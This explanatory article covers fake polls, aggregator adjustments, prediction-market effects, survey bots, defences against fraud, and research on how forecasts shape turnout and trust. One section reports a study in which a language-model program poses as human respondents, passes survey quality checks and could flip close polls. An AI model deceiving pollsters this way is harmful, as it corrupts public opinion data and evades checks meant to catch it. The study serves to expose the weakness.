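| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

An extra point in a polling average can matter in a close race. If polling leads typically miss the result by 5 points, a 2-point lead gives the Democrat a 66% chance of winning and a 3-point lead gives 73%.

The median is safer, but not as safe as the table suggests, because honest polls do not all agree. If nine of them run from −2 to +6 in steps of one point, an invented +12 moves the median from 2 to 2.5. When there are many honest polls, the median's typical error is also about a quarter larger than the mean's, equivalent to discarding more than a third of the polls. No average helps in a race with one honest poll and one fake, and Senate primaries and mayoral elections often have very few polls.

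Poll-based models subtract each firm's lean from its results. This works for a firm that is wrong by a steady amount and has published many polls, but it works badly for a new firm, because one odd poll could be due to chance. Suppose firms' real leans are typically about 2 points and chance moves the lead in a single poll by about 4. The best estimate of a firm's lean is then its average gap from the other firms multiplied by n/(n + 4), where n is the number of polls it has published and the 4 comes from 4²/2².

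For a firm that always adds 10 points, the model subtracts 2 points after one poll and 8 points after sixteen. The first fake poll therefore still has 8 of its 10 added points when it enters the average. In the example with nine honest polls, the adjustment reduces the mean only from 3 to 2.8.

A forger can also get around the adjustment. A firm could publish accurate-looking polls all summer, so that the model estimates its lean as zero, and then add 10 points in the last week, when models give new polls the most weight. Or it could publish a copy of the current average each time. The average would stay the same, but the model would count each copy as new evidence. If the chance error of one poll is 4 points, averaging ten polls reduces it to 1.3 and averaging twenty reduces it to 0.9. With ten real polls and ten copies, the model would calculate an error of 0.9 points when the error is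 still 1.3.

FiftyPlusOne makes the same distinction. It says that its models can compensate for an inaccurate firm, but that a firm has to convince FiftyPlusOne that it is real. Wedgewood did so. Deleting its polls afterwards corrected the average, but people had already read the forecasts that used them.

### Fake polls and market prices

Forgers can profit from fake polls by betting on prediction markets. In July 2017 an organisation called Delphi Analytica released a poll of Michigan's 2018 Senate race in which the musician Kid Rock led the Democratic senator, Debbie Stabenow, by 30% to 26%. The organisation gave few details of its method and none about who ran it, and the FiveThirtyEight analyst Harry Enten concluded that it might never have interviewed anyone. According to Yeargain (2020), in *Fake Polls, Real Consequences*, the poll lowered the price of a Stabenow win on the prediction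 market PredictIt from 78 cents to 63, and the price ended the day at 70.

Someone who bet against Stabenow just before the poll, at roughly 22 cents a share, could have sold at about 37 cents. PredictIt limited each person to $850 per contract, so the profit would have been around $580 before fees. That is modest, but a fake poll costs almost nothing to make, and the exchanges that now dominate the business accept far larger bets.

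Median's polls moved prices much less. Prices did not change noticeably after the Wisconsin and Nevada polls. After the Los Angeles poll, Kalshi's price for a Bass victory rose from about 63 cents to 65 within 15 minutes. On Polymarket, about 20 accounts bought thousands of contracts on Bass six minutes after the post, in a market where a typical trade that week had been under $10. Prakash denied betting on the races. Kalshi found no bets from him, and he apparently had no Polymarket account, according to Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets*.

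Kalshi took the episode as proof that markets filter out misinformation, because traders who act on bad information lose money. A spokesman said that news outlets and campaigns had treated the poll as real while prices barely moved. The comparison is fair, but the test was easy because the main databases had refused Median's polls. A trader who checked there would have found nothing. Wedgewood's polls, however, were in the same databases for months. A trader who relied on a polling average would have used them unknowingly, and any model the trader consulted would have included them too.

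### Slanted polls and Hungary

Pollsters and campaigns can also mislead without inventing anything. Suppose a campaign commissions five honest polls of 600 people in a tied race and publishes only the best one. Chance typically moves the lead in each poll by about 4 points either way, so the published poll will show the candidate ahead by almost 5 points on average, even though every answer in it is real. This is one reason aggregators want to know who paid for a poll and treat campaigns' own polls with suspicion.

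In the autumn of 2026 some Democrats worried that partisan firms were doing this in bulk. A week before the vote, Scher (2026), in *Will Republican Pollsters Try to Skew the Final Averages?*, found that Republican-affiliated firms dominated the polling of some Senate races but had not skewed the averages. The polls did understate Democratic support, but partisan slant was probably not the main cause. *The New York Times*/Siena, the most accurate pollster in the close Senate races, also understated it in Texas.

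Hungary's parliamentary election of April 12, 2026 is a clearer case. Viktor Orbán's Fidesz, in power since 2010, faced Péter Magyar's Tisza. Pollsters close to the government, such as the Nézőpont Institute, had Fidesz several points ahead. Independent firms, such as Medián (no relation to Median Strategies), had Tisza well ahead, in some polls by about 20 points. Tisza won by roughly 15 points and took more than two-thirds of the seats.

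The usual corrections would not have revealed this before the election. If, in round numbers, half of the polls had Fidesz ahead by 5 points and half had Tisza ahead by 15, the mean and the median would both put Tisza ahead by 5, which is 10 points too low. Estimating each firm's lean would have revealed two camps 20 points apart without showing which was wrong. Correcting for the polling error of the previous election would have made the forecast worse, because in 2022 nearly all Hungarian pollsters, including independent ones, had understated Fidesz, which won by almost 20 points.

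Evidence from outside the polls, mainly about who owned and paid each firm, would have helped. A forecaster could reasonably have left out every pollster that depended on the government for its income. The result does not prove that these firms falsified their data. Some people's fear of telling any pollster that they opposed the government may also have inflated Fidesz's figures, but fear alone is a poor explanation because the independent firms polled the same population and found no Fidesz lead.

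### Bots that answer real surveys

An outsider can corrupt an honest firm's poll by answering it many times, and the firm may never notice because its own procedures are sound. Online surveys are the easiest target, since many accept anyone who signs up and most pay a small reward.

The political scientist Sean Westwood tested this in a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. He built a program that used a language model to fill in surveys in the role of a particular person, imitating human behaviour as well as human answers. It passed the standard quality checks 99.8% of the time, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Bots Can Manipulate Online Polls, New Research Shows*.

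Westwood also calculated how many false answers would have changed the polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. Between 10 and 52 would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead, and between 55 and 97 would have pushed a result outside its margin of error.

These numbers are small because the race was close. In a poll of 1,500 people with a lead of 2 points, the leader has only 30 more supporters than the rival, so 31 bots that all back the rival reverse the order. The second range comes from a similar calculation. If 1,000 people split evenly, the margin of error is about 3.1 points, and 67 bots backing one candidate raise that candidate from 50% to just above 53.1%. This second kind of attack, which moves a result beyond the margin of error, is more serious. Reversing a 2-point lead changes the headline but hardly changes a forecast, because a forecast model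 already allows for polling errors larger than that.

Westwood's result shows that a bot can get into a survey, but not how many do. The estimates that pollsters usually cite are older and count all bogus respondents, including real people who click at random to collect the reward. 538's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud* reports that Pew Research Center consistently found that 4% to 7% of respondents were bogus in online polls that anyone can join. Randy Ellison found that a fraud-detection service flagged 30% of respondents in his 2020 polls by their internet addresses, even though he had already used trap questions. That figure is probably too high, because a flagged address is not proof of fraud.

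For an election forecast, the motives of false respondents matter more than their number. Most want money. Two market research firms interviewed people in Venezuela and Bangladesh who earned between $200 and $2,500 a month by faking survey answers, and who have little reason to prefer one American candidate to another. If 5% of the answers are random and split evenly, a poll shows a 60–40 race as 59.5–40.5. If the same 5% all support one candidate in a tied race, the poll shows that candidate ahead by 5 points.

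Random answers do more damage within small groups. In one Pew study, 12% of adults under 30 and 24% of those who gave their ethnicity as Hispanic claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, which fewer than 1% of Americans have. People who say yes to everything will also claim to belong to whatever group the survey is looking for. Weighting can then make things worse. Suppose a poll of 1,000 people should include 100 members of a group but has only 50 real ones and 30 impostors. The pollster counts each of the 80 as 1.25 people, including the impostors, who supply 37.5% of that group's answers.

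### Disclosure and screening

The oldest defence is to make pollsters disclose their methods, as the code of ethics of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) requires of its members. In its response to the Median case, AAPOR (2026) advised journalists to ask about a poll's methods, especially when the result is surprising. Traugott (2026), a former AAPOR president, writes in *Reading the 2026 Polls* that a reader should be able to find the sponsor, the population, the sample and its size, the weighting, the interview method, the dates and the questionnaire.

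Disclosure rules stopped Median, which had nothing to disclose, but they didn't stop Wedgewood, which wrote a normal-looking methods statement. Research 2000 had also supplied full documents for its polls. Radcliffe and colleagues say that AI tools now make convincing documents much easier to produce. Disclosure rules also don't protect against bots, because an honest firm will accurately describe a sample that someone else has corrupted.

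RealClearPolitics kept Wedgewood out. Clement (2026), *The Washington Post*'s polling director, reports in *Another fraudulent pollster is out of business* that the site's director of polling aggregation described the firm as new, with no history on social media and a makeshift website that listed no staff. Excluding firms on these grounds would have stopped every invented firm in 2026, but it also keeps out honest newcomers. It would not have stopped Research 2000, which had been in business for years.

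Asking pollsters to name their staff is easy. Clement found that pollsters who named no staff on their websites accounted for 14% of the national and competitive Senate polls that the *Times* was tracking. One of them, Quantus Insights, posted names and photographs of five people within a week of his column. But Wedgewood had also given FiftyPlusOne names, so FiftyPlusOne now intends to meet new pollsters in person or by video and may examine their raw data.

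Raw data are probably the best of these checks, because a forger has to get thousands of small details right instead of one headline figure. FiftyPlusOne's $900 survey also provided a genuine file from the same supplier to compare with, which is hard to forge. Aggregators cannot afford this for every poll, but they could ask survey suppliers to confirm that a job took place. That would cost the suppliers almost nothing and would have exposed Wedgewood's Mississippi poll in a day.

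In *How Wedgewood's sham polls fooled the media*, the pollster Roth Smith (2026) blames news outlets, rather than aggregators, for creating a market for junk polls by preferring surprising polls to careful ones. Gallup made a similar point about Research 2000, holding that whoever commissions or releases a poll is responsible for it.

### Knowing who answered

The best protection against bots is to choose the respondents instead of letting them volunteer. Many political pollsters contact people from a voter file, the official list of registered voters with phone numbers added, and check that the age and sex they give match the file. Some panels recruit by mailing invitations to randomly chosen addresses, so a bot cannot easily join. In one poll open to volunteers, 20% of young adults agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% in Pew's mail-recruited survey.

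These methods have gaps. Ellison checked 5,000 people from a voter file and found the personal details of more than 90% online, so an impostor with the phone or the survey link could answer the identity questions. The methods are also expensive. FiftyPlusOne's 600 interviews cost $1.50 each, and it estimates that other suppliers would have charged at least ten times as much. The director of the Winthrop Poll in South Carolina told *The New York Times* that his poll, like many others, had given up live telephone interviews because it could not afford them.

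A pollster who cannot afford a fully verified sample can draw half of the respondents from a voter file and half from an online panel, then compare the halves. Suppose the race is tied, each half has 500 real people, and 50 bots join the online half to support one candidate. The online half then shows that candidate ahead by 9 points, while the voter-file half shows a tie. Chance alone produces a gap that large about one time in seven, so one poll would not rule out chance, but a gap that kept appearing in the same direction would. A real difference between people who answer online and people who answer by phone could also produce a persistent gap, so the pollster would still have to find out whether that or the bots caused it.

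Trap questions and checks on how quickly people answer are still worth using against careless humans, but Westwood thinks pollsters who rely on them to catch bots will ultimately fail.

### Legal action

Yeargain argues that US prosecutors could already charge people who publish fake polls to move prediction markets, either with commodities fraud or with wire fraud, which covers schemes to cheat people of money by electronic means. He compares publishing such polls to publishing a false earnings report about a company to profit from its share price.

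The argument is strongest when the forger has placed a bet. Prakash apparently had not, and neither Median nor Wedgewood has a known financial motive. Bass's campaign called for prosecution, but the Department of Justice and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates the markets, did not answer reporters' questions about the case, and California's attorney general declined to comment. Wedgewood may be in a weaker legal position because it raised money from donors for polls. If any of that money was for polls it never conducted, prosecutors would not need an argument about markets.

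Private lawsuits are more straightforward when a customer has paid for the polls, as Daily Kos had. Median had no customers, and the aggregators that Wedgewood deceived had not paid for its polls. The main penalty for both firms was that people stopped using their numbers, but someone who publishes under an invented name can start again under another.

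## 2016 to 2026: effects on voters, campaigns and trust

People can act on a forecast before the vote, so even an honest forecast may change the result. After the 2016 election, Hillary Clinton said that people who hadn't voted because they thought she didn't need them had apologised to her. The main forecasters had put her chance of winning at between 71% and 99%.

### What people make of a win probability

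Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, tested how people interpret election forecasts. They described an invented Senate race to 4,151 members of a Pew survey panel, telling each participant that candidate A shared their views. Participants then saw A's projected share of the vote, A's chance of winning, or both. They treated 55% of the vote and an 87% chance of winning as the same forecast.

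| What people saw | Vote share they expected for A | Chance of winning they gave A |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the probability expected a landslide and were on average 7% more certain who would win. About 9% of them gave the win probability as candidate A's vote share, while under 1% of those who saw only the vote share made the equivalent mistake.

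Nate Silver objected that people who were told 87% and answered 70% were underconfident, the opposite of what the researchers claimed. *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (Gelman, 2020) reprints the exchange. One reply to Silver was that people may lower the probability and still picture an easy win, while people who see an 8-point lead picture a close race. Silver said this relied on untested assumptions. Messing, in *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper*, agrees that a probability gives people a slightly more accurate sense of who will win.

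FiveThirtyEight's podcast also asked how 55% of the vote, plus or minus 2 points, could equal an 87% chance of winning. The figures don't match because Messing's published calculation uses a typical error of 1 point for the margin of error but 4.5 points for the chance of winning. With a typical error of 1 point, a candidate on 55% is almost certain to win. An 87% chance requires a margin of error of about 9 points. The mistake probably had little effect on people's answers, because showing them the margin of error made no difference. But people who saw "55%, plus or minus 2" and gave candidate A a 60% chance were even further from the right answer than the paper implies.

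A later experiment used a real forecast. In *The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations*, Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,934 people in France in the days before the 2022 presidential election and showed some of them *The Economist*'s forecast. Without a forecast, people tended to overestimate the candidates' vote shares. Those who saw only projected vote shares lowered their estimate for Emmanuel Macron by almost 5 points, which made it more accurate. Those who saw only his chance of reaching the run-off raised their estimate by about as much. When people saw both, the two effects cancelled out, but they were better at naming the two candidates who would reach the run-off.

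### Whether forecasts keep people at home

In the Senate experiment, about 93% of people said they would vote, whichever forecast they saw. They could say this without having to vote, so Westwood and colleagues ran a second experiment in which voting cost money. They gave 1,171 people $15 each and had them play five rounds of a game. In each round, players joined a team, saw its supposed vote share and chance of winning, and decided whether to pay $1 to vote for it. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost.

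The chances of winning and vote shares shown to players were random. When the stated chance was 20 points above or below 50%, players were 3.4 percentage points less likely to vote than when it was 50%. When it was 40 points above or below, they were 6.9 points less likely. The vote shares had no detectable effect, but they ranged only from 40% to 60%, which would have made an effect harder to detect.

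Supporters of favourites and underdogs reacted alike, which weakens the claim that forecasts made Clinton lose the election. Suppose each candidate has 1,000 supporters. If forecasts keep 3.4% of both groups at home, the race is still tied. If they keep home 3.4% of the favourite's supporters and none of the underdog's, the favourite loses by 1.7 points, more than Clinton's losing margin in Michigan, Pennsylvania or Wisconsin. If only a quarter of the favourite's supporters see a forecast, the loss shrinks to 0.4 points, enough to explain Clinton's defeat in Michigan but not in the election as a whole.

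Some evidence suggests that the effect was one-sided in 2016. The websites that published probabilities had left-leaning audiences, and more than 30% of Democrats expected Clinton to win comfortably. In surveys since 1952, people who expected one candidate to win easily were about 2.5% less likely to vote than those who expected a close race. But this is a correlation, and people who care less about politics may both pay less attention to the race and vote less.

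Evidence from real elections is mixed. Turnout was 12 points lower in French overseas territories when they voted after exit polls from the mainland had come out, though exit polls leave far less doubt about the result than forecasts do. Telephone calls telling Americans that a race was close raised turnout among those who answered, but postcards with a similar message did not. In a field experiment before the 2010 elections for US governors, economists showed people either a close poll or a lopsided one. The polls changed people's beliefs about how close the race was but not their decisions about whether to vote.

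The psychologist Oleg Urminsky's experiments also found that probabilities make people expect bigger wins, but he doubts that the probabilities reduce turnout. Across four of his studies, with 854 people, the type of forecast had no significant effect on whether people said they would vote. Gelman considers this evidence too noisy to settle the question and says he doesn't know the answer. He is generally sceptical that small interventions have large effects on behaviour, but even a small effect could matter in a close election.

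If forecasts do affect turnout, publishing an accurate forecast can make it wrong, as a reader of Gelman's blog pointed out. Suppose a candidate would have an 80% chance of winning if nobody published a forecast, and that chance falls by 2 points for every 10 points by which the published figure exceeds 50%. Publishing 80% would then reduce the real chance to 74%. Only a forecast of 75% would still be accurate after publication.

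### Candidates, donors and officials

Forecasts may matter more to the few people whose decisions shape a campaign. In October 2016, the FBI director, James Comey, told Congress he was reopening an investigation into Clinton's emails. He later said he had been certain she would win. On election night in 2018, FiveThirtyEight's live forecast handled partial counts badly and briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House. The price of a bet on that outcome then rose above 50 cents on the betting exchange PredictIt, and US government bond yields briefly jumped.

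Two Democratic primaries in August 2026 showed how far this can go. In Wisconsin, Francesca Hong, a democratic socialist, was the favourite for governor. David Crowley, the Milwaukee County executive, had suspended his campaign because of poor polls and a shortage of money, according to Radio Milwaukee's *David Crowley defeats Francesca Hong in Democratic primary for governor* (2026). He returned with the governor's endorsement and won. *Marquette Law Poll Memo* (Franklin, 2026) reports that the university's last poll, in late July, had Hong on 38%, Mandela Barnes on 16% and Crowley on 7%.

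Barnes, a former lieutenant governor, withdrew three days after the poll ended. "It has become very clear who our nominee is going to be," he said, referring to Hong. On the morning of the primary, Crowley's chance of winning on Polymarket was 3.6%. Crowley won by about 3,200 votes, 39.8% to 39.4%, according to Marquette Law School's *David Crowley Wins an Upset with a Familiar Coalition Behind Him*.

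The Marquette poll almost exactly matched Hong's final share of a little over 39%. But it was a mistake to treat her lead as settled, because 34% of the voters it polled were undecided, more than her 31-point lead over Crowley, and most of them seem to have chosen him. Other public polls, and Crowley's own, also had her ahead by double digits in the last weeks. In a memo that NOTUS obtained and reported in *The Democratic Establishment Strikes Back in Wisconsin*, Crowley's campaign argued that the electorate would be far older than the one pollsters were sampling.

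If the polls drove Barnes out, they may have helped prevent the result they pointed to, because his exit left voters who opposed Hong with fewer candidates to choose from. But the polls may not have been his only reason for withdrawing. Soon after he left the race, a newspaper reported that it was looking into allegations about his conduct.

The other primary was for the US Senate in Michigan. The last eight public polls had Abdul El-Sayed, a progressive, ahead of Representative Haley Stevens by double digits, and the day before the vote Kalshi's market gave him a 97% chance. He won by about a point. The Kalshi forecast has a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0009, even though the polls overstated his lead by at least 9 points and he would have lost if they had overstated it by slightly more.

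In the article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, *The New York Times* reports that El-Sayed was confident enough to spend part of the last weekend at a poolside party with social media influencers. Stevens wrote that the polls had "spooked" her and could have paralysed her campaign. Nobody can know whether she would have won if donors and volunteers had expected a close race. In Maine, low poll numbers deprived Governor Janet Mills of money, and she suspended her Senate campaign weeks before the primary.

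Market prices now spread these expectations further. CNN shows Kalshi's prices on television, and *The Wall Street Journal*'s parent company has a similar deal with Polymarket. An adviser to Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, told the *Times* that polls move the markets, which then influence how people vote. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that once people think a result is inevitable, they stop asking which outcome they prefer and ask instead how to position themselves. This is a theory, but it fits what Barnes said when he withdrew.

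### Trust after a wrong forecast

Yang, Cai and colleagues, in *Swaying the Public?*, studied trust in election forecasts by running live forecasts of the 2022 governors' races. Their website predicted the right winner in 32 of 33 states, all but Nevada. They surveyed people in 15 states before and after the vote. Where the forecast was right, trust in it rose by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. In Nevada, trust ended about 0.3 points lower than the team estimates it would have been after a correct forecast. That loss is small, and the evidence for it comes from one state.

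Yang, Mortenson and colleagues (2024, *In Dice We Trust*) had 498 people go through ten simulated presidential elections and choose a forecasting website each time. Participants' trust depended strongly on whether the forecasts had been right. Changing the displayed probabilities to offset people's usual misreadings made little difference.

This reaction is unfair to careful forecasters. If favourites with a true 70% chance lose three elections in ten, a forecaster who gives them 70% and one who gives them 99% both pick the wrong winner three times. People who judge forecasters only by the winner have no reason to prefer the accurate one.

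Trust in the elections themselves seems to depend more on who wins. In a July Pew survey reported by SSRS (2026), 55% of Americans were confident that the midterms would be fair and accurate, down from 61% before the 2024 election and 64% in 2022. For *Through a Live Elections Dashboard, Darkly*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people in 2024 to rate their confidence in the presidential vote count on a six-point scale. Republicans started at 3.9 and Democrats at 5.3. As Donald Trump took the lead on election night, Republicans' confidence rose by about 1 point and Democrats' fell by about half a point.

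The same experiment tested whether live forecasts could reduce suspicion of fraud. Some people saw a dashboard with forecasts of how each candidate's share might change as more votes came in, and others saw one without them. The forecasts reduced belief that there was evidence of fraud by about 0.6 points. This result is tentative, because only 167 people answered the election-night surveys and the true effect could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.1 points. It also provides little evidence about how a badly wrong forecast affects the losing side, since most forecasters had called the 2024 race a toss-up.

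### Forecasts as evidence of fraud

People use forecasts to judge whether a result is honest. In 2020, some Americans called the changes in the vote count "statistically unlikely" and took a late shift towards Joe Biden in Pennsylvania as a sign of fraud. The shift came from mail ballots, which officials there counted later. Others made the same argument from polls on social media.

How suspicious an upset should look depends on how common fraud is. The table shows how likely readers should think it is that an upset came from officials falsifying the count. This assumes that a false count always produces an upset, and that readers take the forecast's probability of an upset as the chance of one in an honest count.

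| Forecast chance of an upset | Officials falsify 1 election in 1,000 | Officials falsify half of elections |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 91% |
| 1% | 9% | 99% |

An upset is weak evidence of fraud where fraud is rare, and people in places where fraud is common already had reason to suspect it before they saw a forecast. The table also shows how an overconfident forecast can do harm. If the real chance of an upset was 10% and the forecaster said 1%, readers who believed the forecast would overestimate the probability that an honest upset was fraudulent by a factor of about nine.

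Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor had both features that people found suspicious in 2020. Crowley, the winner, had started the day at 3.6%, and the Associated Press could not call the race until early the next morning because Milwaukee's votes were counted late, according to Lee (2026), *Crowley Beats Hong in Wisconsin Gubernatorial Democratic Primary*. Before the call, Hong had urged her supporters to unite behind whoever won.

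Forecasters who blame every miss on fraud can never be proved wrong, but if they accept every official count, they may train their models on falsified results, such as Russia's. To tell whether fraud explains a miss, they need evidence that depends on neither the forecast nor the announced result, such as a hand recount of paper ballots or the tally sheets that Venezuela's opposition published. Even a very regular pattern of errors doesn't prove fraud, because an honest mistake, such as the pollsters' misjudgment of turnout in 2026, can produce one.

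### What forecasters and governments could change

After 2016, Gelman and the political scientist Julia Azari recommended reporting a vote share with a margin of error instead of a probability of winning. Newspapers used to call a race a statistical tie if a candidate had 52% with a margin of 4 points, but those figures imply an 84% chance of winning the popular vote. The French experiment supports the recommendation, because vote shares made people's expectations more accurate. The objection is that people who see only vote shares think races are closer than they are and largely ignore the margin. In US presidential elections, a national vote share also doesn't account for the Electoral College.

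The best compromise is probably to publish both, as FiftyPlusOne did in 2026, because the French participants who saw both were better at naming the candidates who would advance. FiveThirtyEight's podcast cited Westwood and colleagues' study as a reason the site switched from percentages to odds, such as 1 in 5.

Forecasters could also register their models before an election, as Barnfield and colleagues registered their experiment, so that nobody could try dozens of rules after the vote and publish the best. But forecasters sometimes need to fix a model while it is running, as FiveThirtyEight did with its live forecast on election night in 2018. A public log of every change would therefore be more practical than forbidding changes, though proving forecasting skill would still take decades of elections.

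Publishing data and code would let outsiders check forecasts. Pitas (2023), in *Europepolls*, released polling data on 120 European elections and argues that closed data and methods make it easier for campaigns to use forecasting to manipulate voters. Pitas concedes that most of the public lacks the skills to check a model, and that it is hard to rule out tampering in polls copied from Wikipedia. Pollsters may also claim ownership of their figures. Publishing data can also help forgers, who can study the genuine files.

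French law bans publishing new polls on election day and the day before, and Italy's ban covers the last 15 days before a vote. In Britain, campaign strategists have called for a ban on polls, according to a Politico report cited in *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?* (2025). The best argument for a ban is the fall in turnout in the French overseas territories, but that supports withholding exit polls until voting ends more than it supports banning earlier polls.

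A ban also limits free speech, and Canada's Supreme Court struck down a three-day ban on those grounds in 1998. Under a ban, campaigns and donors would still have private polls, while voters would rely on rumours and foreign websites. An Italian-style ban would have kept the last Marquette poll out of the news, but Crowley's own survey also showed him far behind, so the candidates would still have thought Hong was winning.

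Grimmer, Knox and Westwood want less reliance on probabilities. In *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*, they argue that if nobody can check a model's probabilities, nobody can know whether they reflect anything real, or whether changes in them mean more than a television pundit's musings. Gelman replies that journalists and gamblers will combine the polls into a forecast anyway, so somebody should do it well. The Wisconsin primary supports him on that point, because CNN's viewers would still have seen betting market prices if every modeller had stopped publishing probabilities.
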